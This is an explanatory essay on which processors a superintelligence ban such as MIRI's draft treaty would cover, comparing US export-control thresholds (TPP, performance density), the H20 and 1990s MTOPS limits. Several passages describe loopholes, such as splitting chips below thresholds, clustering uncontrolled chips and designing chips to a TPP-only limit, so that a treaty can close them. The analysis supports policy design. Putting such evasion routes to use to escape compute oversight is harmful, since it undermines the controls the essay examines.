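# Which processors a ban on superintelligence would cover: performance thresholds, older chips and consumer hardware

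## Why would a ban have to say which processors it covers?

Artificial superintelligence is AI that would outperform people at every cognitive task. Nobody has built it, though many AI companies aim to. Some researchers want governments to ban attempts to build it, at least until someone knows how to make it safe. To enforce a ban, inspectors would need something they can find and count, and several proposals use computing hardware for this.

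A ban that restricts processors needs a rule for which ones it covers, called its coverage line. Such a ban would clearly cover a warehouse full of Nvidia's AI processors but not a pocket calculator. The cases in between are harder to classify, such as the graphics card in a gaming PC, an old server in a university basement or the chip inside a new laptop.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty with commentary, detailed enough to show what a line between covered and uncovered processors has to do. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers expect catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to other states. It legally defines superintelligence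 as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and the MIRI team reports that many put the chance at around 10%. The team concedes that the political will for a treaty does not exist and calls its own numbers best guesses.

### Why the proposals act on chips

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI systems by what the systems can do, but no one can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before it is trained. They therefore fall back on limiting the amount of arithmetic used in training, which a developer can estimate in advance. A modern AI model consists largely of billions of adjustable numbers. Training feeds it data and repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve its output, and each adjustment takes a vast amount of multiplication and addition.

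The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations it performs, and the speed of hardware is measured in FLOP/s, the number it performs per second. Dividing a run's FLOP by the hardware's FLOP/s gives the time the run takes. Hardware speed is commonly compared with that of the H100, an Nvidia data-center processor that performs 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers.

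The MIRI draft contains two main limits on training:

- Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, obtain approval and accept monitoring.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may carry out the run at all, apart from specific exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

Another limit, 10^23 FLOP, applies to further training of existing models. Developers have openly released the weights of many of these models, so a treaty cannot stop people from using them, but it could stop large modifications.

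These limits are below current practice. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 at that date. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. The MIRI team deliberately set the prohibition low as a buffer against better algorithms. It considers models trained with around 10^22 FLOP harmless so far.

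The limits also show why controlling hardware is a useful way to enforce a ban. One H100 running at its full rated speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 117 days and 10^24 in about 32 years, while a thousand would reach 10^24 in under twelve days. Real training wastes perhaps half of a chip's speed, but developers can make up for this by using 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. A run of 10^25 FLOP in three months takes roughly 1,300 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chips for that run would cost about $40 million, not counting buildings, networking or electricity. An H100 also draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, and a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city.

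Chips on this scale are hard to hide, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, using a process that perhaps two or three plants support. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print these chips, and two or three firms dominate production of the fast memory placed beside them. China's own emerging supply chain, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge, weakens this bottleneck but doesn't remove it. Algorithms have no comparable bottleneck, and MIRI considers software much harder to monitor and regulate than nuclear weapons.

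Other proposals have drawn on similar reasoning. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium in October 2023. In 2025 Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues set out a global regime for compute governance, which they described as building a "pause button". Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, published the same year, argues for closing the gates to superintelligence. In 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers examined security mechanisms inside chips that could let authorities govern their use remotely. They estimated that versions able to withstand a state that cheats covertly would take two to five years to develop. Such mechanisms would do little about chips that people already own unless someone retrofits them.

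### Four kinds of processor, one kind of arithmetic

A central processing unit (CPU) runs a computer's operating system and ordinary programs. It has a modest number of powerful cores that are good at long chains of varied instructions. A graphics processing unit (GPU) spreads work over thousands of simple arithmetic units that run in parallel. Engineers developed GPUs to compute the pixels of an image at once, and gaming GPUs still do this in home PCs.

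Training an AI model, like rendering graphics, requires huge numbers of multiplications that do not depend on one another. Manufacturers build data-center accelerators for this work. Some, like the H100, grew out of graphics processors, while others, like Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), began as AI hardware. Accelerators have specialised circuits for multiplying large grids of numbers, very fast memory, and links that let thousands of chips work on one model. Integrated chips combine general-purpose cores, graphics and often a small neural processor in a single component. Examples include Apple's M series and the chips in phones and game consoles.

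All four perform the same operations, multiplication and addition, but they differ in how fast they do so, how quickly they can fetch numbers from memory, and how well they work with other chips. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. At that ratio, a home PC would need one to just over three years to perform 10^22 FLOP, and a century or more to perform 10^24, assuming the model fits in its memory.

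The MIRI team acknowledges in its notes that "there isn't a bright line that distinguishes AI chips from non-AI chips." Its draft definition describes AI chips as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", lists GPUs, TPUs and neural processors, and adds that the term may include hardware made for another purpose that can be effectively repurposed. Read literally, this covers gaming cards, which are GPUs, and the neural processors in many phones. A bracketed note leaves the precise definition to an annex that no one has written.

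Scher and colleagues try to avoid this difficulty by counting total capacity. Their treaty would require monitoring for any group of AI chips that adds up to more than sixteen H100s, regardless of the type of chip. This works well for large data centers, but someone still has to define which chips to add up. At MIRI's ratio, between 48 and 160 home PCs match sixteen H100s, and a large gaming café might hold that many. Whether the treaty covers the café would then depend on whether gaming cards count as AI chips. The test in the commentary is whether their owner "could" configure them for AI.

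The trade rules also depend on which chips count as AI chips. The draft subjects sales of AI chips between member states to tracking and leaves sales of other advanced chips between them unrestricted. In its commentary on that article, the MIRI team is more confident, and writes that inspectors could easily tell AI chips from smartphone chips because AI chips have large, fast memory and specialised circuits. Both remarks are reasonable if they describe different parts of the range. An H100 is easy to tell from a phone chip, but a high-end gaming card or a large integrated chip is much harder to classify. The team adds that the distinction is easy with current designs, which could change.

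### What export rules offer, and what they are for

Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency of the US Commerce Department, has used numerical tests to decide which processors in this range need a licence for sale abroad. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. These rules are the natural starting point because they contain exact figures that chip makers already have to apply and that officials have revised in the light of experience. The MIRI team uses TPP in its definition of an H100-equivalent and cites the American controls as a precedent for the restrictions it proposes on chip transfers.

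Export controls, however, have a narrower aim than a ban. BIS has described the 2022 and 2023 rules as restricting China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". When it announced a further rule in November 2026, BIS (2026) cited national security alongside a commitment to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology. An agency with these aims wants most of the world to buy the chips. (BIS now writes "super intelligence" where earlier rules referred to artificial intelligence, so the phrase in its documents covers ordinary AI hardware, not the superintelligence that a ban would forbid.)

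Until recently the controls applied mainly when chips were sold or shipped. A company headquartered in China needed a licence to obtain the listed chips, but it was less clear whether it could rent the same computing power from a data center in a third country, as the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The November rule closes much of that gap. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence for chips in any data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 760 H100s, to companies from China, other countries under a US arms embargo, or Macau. Data centers already serving such customers above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*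 (2026) points out that a chip that has been in a foreign data center for years can need new authorisation if its operator begins to serve these customers.

American controls therefore no longer stop at the border, which brings them closer to what a ban would require. But they still depend on who the customer is. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the rule's stated purpose, which is to keep "certain foreign actors" from using American computing power against the United States. An American company may buy as many of the same chips as it can afford for a domestic data center.

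A ban on superintelligence has no approved customers. It has to apply to American and Chinese companies alike, to the governments that sign it, and to the chips that people already own. Scher and colleagues reject tracking only new chips, even though these will soon outnumber old ones, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. They also reject voluntary registration, since each major power would assume that the other was hiding something. Smuggling makes existing chips harder to trace. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have already reached China illegally. Their draft gives governments 120 days to locate every group of chips above the sixteen-H100 limit, although their own timetable allows two years to find the smallest of these groups.

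The search could in principle extend into homes, and anyone drafting a ban has to decide whether it will. The MIRI team would not take it that far, and its timetable for registering hardware lists "Never" for a single H100.

A treaty cannot simply copy the performance thresholds in US export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may leave a chip uncontrolled because selling it abroad would do little to help a rival's military, but a hundred thousand of those chips could still train a model well over the treaty's limits. Conversely, a chip that BIS restricts may be harmless if someone owns only one.

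### Two ways to get the line wrong

A ban can cover harmless machines. If it covers gaming cards or laptops, inspectors have millions of sites to worry about, and hobbyists, schools and studios take on legal duties for equipment far too weak for a dangerous training run. Scher and colleagues wanted a limit that nobody would cross by having "a few old gaming consoles laying around". They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and they consider it morally undesirable to try. Some military and intelligence data centers also exceed the limit while doing work unrelated to AI. The draft would still require enough access to confirm this, possibly by less intrusive methods.

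The opposite mistake is to leave out hardware that can do real damage. Individually weak chips can add up if someone connects enough of them, and a threshold based on the speed of one chip would not account for their combined power. Progress in algorithms is a harder problem, because it can make a safe threshold unsafe without any change in the hardware. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, which is the level at which monitoring begins under the MIRI draft. A single invention can also bring a sudden jump. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving, or nearly two years of progress at once.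 The threefold rate is an average over past language models and may not hold, but it is the reason the MIRI draft restricts research on algorithms as well as hardware. Without such restrictions, Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

Reducing one of these errors usually increases the other, and the right balance depends on how a person sees the risk. The MIRI team thinks a single missed project could cause human extinction, so it accepts a good deal of intrusion. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely, or who thinks superintelligence needs far more computing power than 10^24 FLOP, would set the threshold much higher so that the ban affected fewer people. Even those who share the team's premises have not settled on one figure. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the text on the website of the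 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets a limit of sixteen H100s. An annotation notes that this is twice what the book gives as clearly safe, but judges it "likely still safe for some time yet". Both versions treat the numbers as provisional and would let the head of the treaty's technical body change the training limits and the permitted size of a chip cluster immediately, for up to thirty days, if waiting for a vote posed a security risk.

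## How do United States export rules measure a processor?

BIS's Commerce Control List covers goods that need a licence for some destinations, and advanced computing chips fall under entry 3A090. To find out whether a chip belongs in that entry, a manufacturer calculates the chip's TPP and its performance density, which is TPP per square millimetre of silicon.

### Total processing performance

In the technical notes to 3A090, BIS defines TPP with a short formula:

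TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of the computation in neural networks. The formula includes the 2 because the industry conventionally counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the FLOP/s figure on the chip's datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies, or in the longer one if their lengths differ. If a chip contains several processing units, the manufacturer adds up their TPPs.

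The H100's 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers amount to 495 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or 15,840.

The formula includes bit length because chips can trade precision for speed. A 16-bit format can represent about 65,000 different values and an 8-bit format only 256, but 8-bit numbers take less circuitry to multiply and less time to move. A limit on operations alone would have to specify a format, because the same chip could exceed the limit in one format and fall below it in another. Multiplying by the bit length removes most of the difference between formats. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800, one of the main thresholds in the rules, with either 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones.

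The conversion doesn't give the same TPP for every format. Weather and physics simulations use 64-bit numbers, on which the H100 performs only 34 trillion FLOP/s, for a TPP of 2,176. BIS therefore counts whichever format gives the highest result. If Nvidia could choose the format, it could rate the H100 at 2,176, and 3A090 would not cover the chip at all.

Datasheets often advertise twice the speed that BIS counts, because they assume sparsity. Many of the numbers in a trained neural network are close to zero, and a developer can set some of them to exactly zero with little loss of quality. The H100 can skip these zeros if they follow a fixed pattern, two in every group of four. BIS counts only the speed on dense data, where the chip skips nothing. The extra speed depends on how a developer has prepared the model, and a developer who trains a model in the ordinary way gets none of it. According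 to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a paper on metering the computing power of different makers' chips, AMD specifies 1,307.4 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s for its MI300X accelerator on dense data and 2,614.9 trillion with sparsity. The dense figure gives a TPP of 20,918, while the sparse one would give 41,838.

TPP is a theoretical peak, which BIS bases on the highest rate the manufacturer claims. The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to run a test, but the accuracy of the number depends on the manufacturer's claim.

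### Performance density

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and a finished chip may contain several. BIS counts the area of every logic die made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it. Most manufacturers adopted these transistors with the 16- and 14-nanometre generations, about a decade ago. BIS does not count the memory stacks beside an accelerator's processor.

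The H100 has one logic die of about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,840 / 814, or about 19.5. AMD's MI300X has eight dies that do the arithmetic, stacked on four that handle memory and communication. All twelve have non-planar transistors, so all twelve count toward the applicable area, and the four that do no AI arithmetic lower the chip's density. A chip made entirely with older, flat transistors has no applicable area, so the density test, read literally, cannot apply to it, and only a TPP of 4,800 or more would bring it under control.

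BIS added a density test in October 2023. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that a buyer could otherwise get around the rules by buying more of the smaller data-center chips and combining them. If Nvidia divided the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,960, which is below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.5, so the chip would still be covered under the density test.

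However, no chip with a TPP below 1,600 falls under 3A090, whatever its density. If Nvidia divided the H100 into nine chips, each would have a TPP of 1,760 and BIS would still control it, but a tenth of an H100 would have a TPP of 1,584 and anyone could export it. A buyer who connected ten of these smaller chips would have nearly an H100 again, with some performance lost to communication between them. BIS can tolerate this if the extra chips, boards and cables make evasion unattractive. A ban on superintelligence would have to account for a government or company that was willing to pay for them.

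Density also separates chips with the same TPP. Two chips might each have a TPP of 2,000, one with a modern die of 300 square millimetres and the other with a die of 700. BIS puts the smaller chip, with a density of 6.7, in its strictest category and leaves the larger one, with a density of 2.9, uncontrolled. Ten thousand of either would complete a training run in the same time. The distinction makes sense for a trade agency because the denser chip usually costs less to make and power, so it is more useful to a rival. It makes less sense for a treaty that limits total operations. The best argument for keeping it is that a cluster of less efficient chips needs more electricity and building space, which makes it easier for inspectors to find.

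### The thresholds in force

Two paragraphs of 3A090 cover processors. Paragraph .a contains the most powerful chips, and paragraph .b a band just below them. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) sets out the conditions for each, which combine as follows:

| TPP | Performance density | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a |
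| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | Under 1.6 | Neither |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | Under 3.2 | Neither |
| Under 1,600 | Any | Neither |

A separate note exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers neither design nor market for data centers.

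In practice, almost no chips fall in the fourth row of the table. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 has a density below 1.6 only if its die area exceeds 1,500 square millimetres, and current lithography machines print at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure. A data-center chip with one modern die therefore falls under 3A090 whenever its TPP reaches 2,400. Between 1,600 and 2,400, a manufacturer can still avoid the rule by using a large die. The die has to be larger than 500 square millimetres at a TPP of 1,600, and larger than about 750 just under 2,400.

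These figures date from *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in which BIS replaced the four-part test of the year before. One commenter had complained that only a small group of experts could understand the original rule. BIS disagreed, but it rewrote 3A090 partly to simplify the calculations. A treaty would also need simple calculations, since officials in many countries, and perhaps individual owners, would have to reach the same answer about the same chip.

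The thresholds have remained in place through several later rule changes. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes them as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration published in January 2025. But the thresholds are older than that scheme, and they stayed when BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). National Law Review and Morrison Foerster both list the November rule's changes, and neither list includes a change to the TPP or density figures. 3A090 also has a paragraph .c, which covers stacks of high-bandwidth memory sold separately from a processor.

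The November rule made it harder for some chip designers to show that a chip falls outside paragraph .a. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, cannot easily tell from a wafer how fast the finished product will be. Since January 2025, under *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS has therefore presumed that certain advanced logic chips are data-center chips under 3A090.a unless the companies involved can show otherwise. According to National Law Review, the November rule removes two ways for designers based in, or owned from, China and several dozen other countries to overcome that presumption. These designers now generally need BIS to approve or authorise them. A treaty could likewise treat an advanced chip as covered until its maker proved otherwise, so that inspectors would not need to measure every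 unfamiliar chip themselves.

### Applying the formula to other makers

The formula applies to any company's chips, not only Nvidia's. Google's TPU v4, an accelerator Google built for its own data centers, performs 275 trillion operations per second on either 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 2,200 at 8 bits and 4,400 at 16 bits, and the higher figure counts. This is below 4,800, but Google has said that the die is smaller than 600 square millimetres, so the chip's density is above 7.3, which puts it in paragraph .a.

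Huawei's Ascend 910B, one of the main Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's accelerators, is harder to rate because Huawei has never published its specifications. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* uses an estimate of 376 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and compares it with another of 400 trillion. These give TPPs of 6,016 and 6,400, both well over 4,800, so the chip's classification is the same under either estimate. If a treaty set its limit at 6,200, the classification would depend on which estimate was used.

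The same paper found a more confusing case in the Chinese company Hygon, which sells a K100 and a K100-AI. An inspector who relied on the product name could easily misclassify one of them. Public sources list the K100 at 24.5 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 392, far below every threshold. They list the K100-AI at 192 trillion, which gives it a TPP of 3,072. Assuming that Hygon uses a modern process, the K100-AI would belong in paragraph .a if its die area were under about 519 square millimetres and in paragraph .b if it were larger, up to 1,920.

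If a maker publishes no performance figures, inspectors could time the chip on a standard set of multiplications. Real programs never quite reach the theoretical peak, so the measured speed would be a minimum for that peak. The test could prove that a chip was above a limit, but not that it was below one.

BIS also uses TPP to measure groups of chips. In its November 2026 rule on remote access, BIS expressed the limit of about 760 H100s as 12 million "aggregate TPP". According to WilmerHale, aggregate TPP is the total for all the advanced chips and listed equipment in the group. Separate data centers count as one if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole. The MIRI draft's limit of sixteen H100s equals 253,440 aggregate TPP, about one forty-seventh of the BIS limit.

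The BIS total, however, includes only hardware that BIS controls, meaning chips under 3A090 and the computers and other products that contain them. Ten thousand chips with a TPP of 1,584 each would add up to 15.8 million, but none of them would count. If a treaty copied this method, an entire data center could escape its limits by using only chips outside its definition. The treaty could prevent this by adding up every processor in a facility, but inspectors would then have to count ordinary office computers too.

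### What TPP leaves out

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate when it always has numbers ready to work on. In practice a chip has to fetch those numbers from memory, and often from other chips, which can slow it down. The table below compares five accelerators, using estimates for Huawei and manufacturers' specifications for the rest. The last column divides each chip's 16-bit speed by its memory bandwidth, which gives the number of operations a program must perform on each byte it reads to keep the chip fully busy.

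| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,840 | 80 | 3,350 | 296 |
| AMD MI300X | 20,918 | 192 | 5,300 | 247 |
| Google TPU v4 | 4,400 | 32 | 1,200 | 229 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 6,016–6,400 | 64 | 1,600 | 235–250 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 4,000 | 37 |

Engineers use this ratio in the roofline model. *CUDABench* (2026), a test of how well language models write programs for Nvidia GPUs, uses the roofline model to judge those programs. A program that performs few operations on each byte is limited by memory bandwidth (memory-bound), while one that performs many is limited by the arithmetic rate that TPP measures (compute-bound).

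Training a large model from scratch is mostly compute-bound. The developer feeds in thousands of words at a time, so the chip uses each of the model's numbers many times after reading it once. But a language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the entire model for each token. A model with 70 billion numbers at 8 bits each takes up 70 GB. An H100 can read that much about 48 times per second, so with ordinary methods it can write at most about 48 tokens per second for a single user. This uses well under 1% of its arithmetic capacity. Operators make better use of the chip by serving many users at once, but memory often remains the limit.

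Nvidia designed the H20 with this difference in mind, for sale in China under the 2023 rules. Its TPP is 2,368, just below 2,400. Nvidia kept the H100's 814-square-millimetre die but cut the arithmetic speed to less than a sixth, so the density is about 2.9, just under 3.2. The H20 therefore fell outside 3A090 on both tests. But it has more memory than the H100 and reads it about 20% faster, so it can generate about 57 tokens per second for a single user of the same 70 GB model. The H100 is up to 6.7 times as fast for training from scratch.

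A chip's memory size determines whether a model fits on it. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 GB at 8 bits each. Nine H100s or four MI300Xs can hold them. Training takes several times as much memory as generating text, because the chips must also store intermediate results and a running record of how each parameter has been changing.

The original 2022 rule also tested the speed of the links between chips, which matters when a model or a training run is spread over several of them. BIS dropped that test in 2023. In the simplest form of training on many chips, each chip works on different data, and after every step the chips combine their proposed adjustments to the model. For the 70-billion-number model at 16 bits per number, the adjustments take up 140 GB per step. The H100's links carry 900 GB/s, and the MI300X's seven links carry 128 GB/s each, or 896 GB/s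 in total, so either chip could send the adjustments in about 0.16 seconds. A home internet connection of one gigabit per second would take nearly 19 minutes. Developers can compress the adjustments or exchange them less often, but this usually makes training somewhat less efficient. Links matter much less for generating text with a small model, since each chip can hold its own copy and answer different users.

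Software determines how much of a chip's theoretical speed a developer gets. Most AI researchers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to another maker's chips can take months of engineering. Speed also varies with the quality of the code, even on a single chip. *CUDABench* scores a program by dividing the speed it achieves by the highest speed the hardware allows for that kind of work, and reports that better code could bring memory-bound programs much closer to that limit. Such improvements make existing chips more useful without changing their TPP, so a threshold based on TPP does not capture them.

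Scher and colleagues accept that these other properties affect performance but argue that operations per second matter most, so their treaty counts chips by that measure. The table partly supports this. The H100, MI300X, TPU v4 and Ascend 910B come from four companies, yet all have between 229 and 296 operations per byte. Designers of general-purpose accelerators tend to balance arithmetic with memory, so TPP is a reasonable guide to a chip's overall performance. It is also the right measure for large training runs, the treaty's main target.

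The H20 shows why that may not last. Once a government sets a limit on TPP, a manufacturer can improve everything else. Under the MIRI draft, an unmonitored group of chips could contain up to 107 H20s, because together they have slightly less TPP than sixteen H100s. They would have eight times the memory and memory bandwidth of the sixteen H100s. They would be no faster at training a model from scratch, but they could run many more copies of an existing one. They would also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by generating many attempts at a task and receiving scores for them. Reinforcement learning has become an important part of training, and much of the work is text generation.

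BIS has already added a limit on memory bandwidth to one part of its rules. Since January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it has reviewed some exports to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a chip qualifies for this review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The MIRI draft counts chips by TPP alone, so it would need a similar second limit to prevent manufacturers from designing chips to evade it.

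## How have the American thresholds moved, and what moved them?

The thresholds in 3A090 date from 2022 and 2023, too recent to show how well a limit on computing performance holds up over time. Older American controls offer a longer record. In the 1990s the United States required licences to export fast computers to countries such as China and Russia, and successive administrations kept raising the limit as ordinary machines caught up with it. A treaty that fixed a processor speed today would face the same pressure to raise its limit.

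### The computer controls of the 1990s

American officials worried that other governments would use supercomputers to design nuclear weapons, simulate nuclear tests and direct forces in battle. They rated each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Like TPP, MTOPS was a calculated peak that took account of the length of the numbers. It counted a 32-bit operation as two-thirds of a 64-bit operation and a 16-bit operation as half, whereas TPP counts operations in proportion to their length.

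In 1992 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS, as McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) recount in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress. The department raised this to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994. In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies in Tier 1 needed no licence, while Tier 4 countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. Most of the argument was about Tier 3, a group of about fifty countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. Military buyers there needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS, but the limit for civilian buyers was higher and rose quickly:

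| Date announced | Tier 3 civilian limit (MTOPS) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | A study expected American computers of this speed to be widely available by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Rapid progress in computer technology |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Processors that makers expected to mass-produce within six months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | An eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS, expected in early 2001 |
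| January 2001 | 85,000 | President Clinton saw no meaningful standard and favoured ending the controls |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | A popular server with 32 Intel Itanium processors |

The limit rose 27-fold in about six years, doubling roughly every fifteen months. From August 2000 it also applied to military buyers. Individual processors had a separate limit. The Commerce Department (1999) raised it from 1,200 to 1,900 MTOPS because, according to the under secretary responsible, the processors were used in "almost every personal and business computer".

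In 1999 a desktop computer exceeded an American export threshold. Apple launched the Power Mac G4, which was made for graphics professionals, on 31 August that year. The 450 MHz version was rated at 2,775 MTOPS, above the 2,000 at which special rules began for Tier 3, according to TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* Steve Jobs, Apple's interim chief executive, told an audience in Paris that the company was "prohibited from exporting it to over 50 nations worldwide", as HPCwire (1999) reported. Apple's advertising went further and claimed that the US government had classified the computer as a weapon, a claim that Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4* still repeats.

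Both claims were exaggerated. The *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), issued by BIS's predecessor, the Bureau of Export Administration, took effect four weeks before the launch. It let civilian buyers in Tier 3 countries receive computers up to 12,300 MTOPS without a licence. Apple had to notify the government first, and needed a licence only if an agency objected within ten days. Military buyers did need a licence, but a computer under export controls is not legally a weapon, as TechJunkie points out.

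The government had already decided that computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS were too common to control. But a 1997 law required the President to report to Congress and then wait 180 days before raising the level at which exporters had to give notice, so the change did not take effect until 23 January 2000. For nearly five months, Apple had to follow rules that officials considered unworkable. A treaty that required every member to ratify a new threshold could remain out of date for much longer. The emergency power in the MIRI draft would shorten the wait but give a single official a lot of authority.

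Ordinary computers kept improving. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktops in 2004 had ratings between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so in 1996 many of them would have needed a licence for export to a Russian university. TechJunkie roughly calculated that the iPhone 5s of 2013 reached about 40,000 MTOPS, well above the limit for Chinese buyers in August 2000.

### The lower bound of controllability

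The Clinton administration based its 1996 limits largely on *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart of Stanford University. They reasoned that controls could not work below a certain speed, called the lower bound of controllability, because computers that fast were already widely available. They put this bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and expected it to reach 7,000 by 1997.

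The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the study in GAO's *Export Controls* (1998). It listed six factors that Goodman and his colleagues thought made a computer easier or harder to control:

- its speed
- how easily an owner can upgrade it
- its physical size
- how many units the maker sells
- whether the maker sells directly or through resellers
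- the price of the cheapest version

A manufacturer can keep track of room-sized machines installed for a few dozen customers, but not of small computers that shops sell by the thousand. The Stanford team also assumed that a model could no longer be controlled about two years after it went on sale, because owners would replace their machines and the manufacturer would lose track of the old ones.

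These factors still rank AI hardware reasonably well. At the prices that Scher and colleagues use, a server with eight H100s costs about $250,000, and few sellers supply it. A gaming card costs far less, and ordinary shops sell it. Older data-center chips are likely to become harder to trace as their first owners resell them, though they remain just as fast.

In a follow-up study, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, set out three conditions that must hold if controls are to work:

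- Some important military problems cannot be solved well without fast computers.
- Countries of concern have the expertise to work on those problems.
- Something about the computers makes it possible to control them.

A workable limit therefore has to be high enough to enforce and low enough to block dangerous work. If the computers that nobody can control become fast enough for that work, no limit on individual machines will meet both conditions.

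GAO found no empirical evidence or analysis behind the Stanford team's claim that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The team's estimates of how many units would be hard to track ranged from 200 to several thousand, and the team did not calculate the cost of tracking them. Officials couldn't explain why they had then set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS, within the range that the team considered uncontrollable. GAO also found that foreign competitors were not the main problem, since Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom had similar controls and subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad.

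The lower bound depended partly on policy. American companies wanted to sell fast computers widely, and the government wasn't willing to pay to track each one. Governments that feared extinction would probably accept much higher costs, so they could enforce a lower limit than the Commerce Department could. Even so, a low enough limit would cover so many devices that inspecting them would be impractical or too intrusive.

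### Clusters and the end of MTOPS

Buyers could get around limits on single machines by linking slower computers together, as Goodman and his colleagues had already noticed. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that by December 2000 people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the limit for one computer was 28,000. GAO's examples included a cluster at a research center in India, a Tier 3 country. In 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox had also found that Chinese users were combining lower-end machines. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security".

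Experts at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one. Without a manufacturer's software, the operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand. This obstacle became smaller as people wrote better software, so a treaty should not rely on it for decades.

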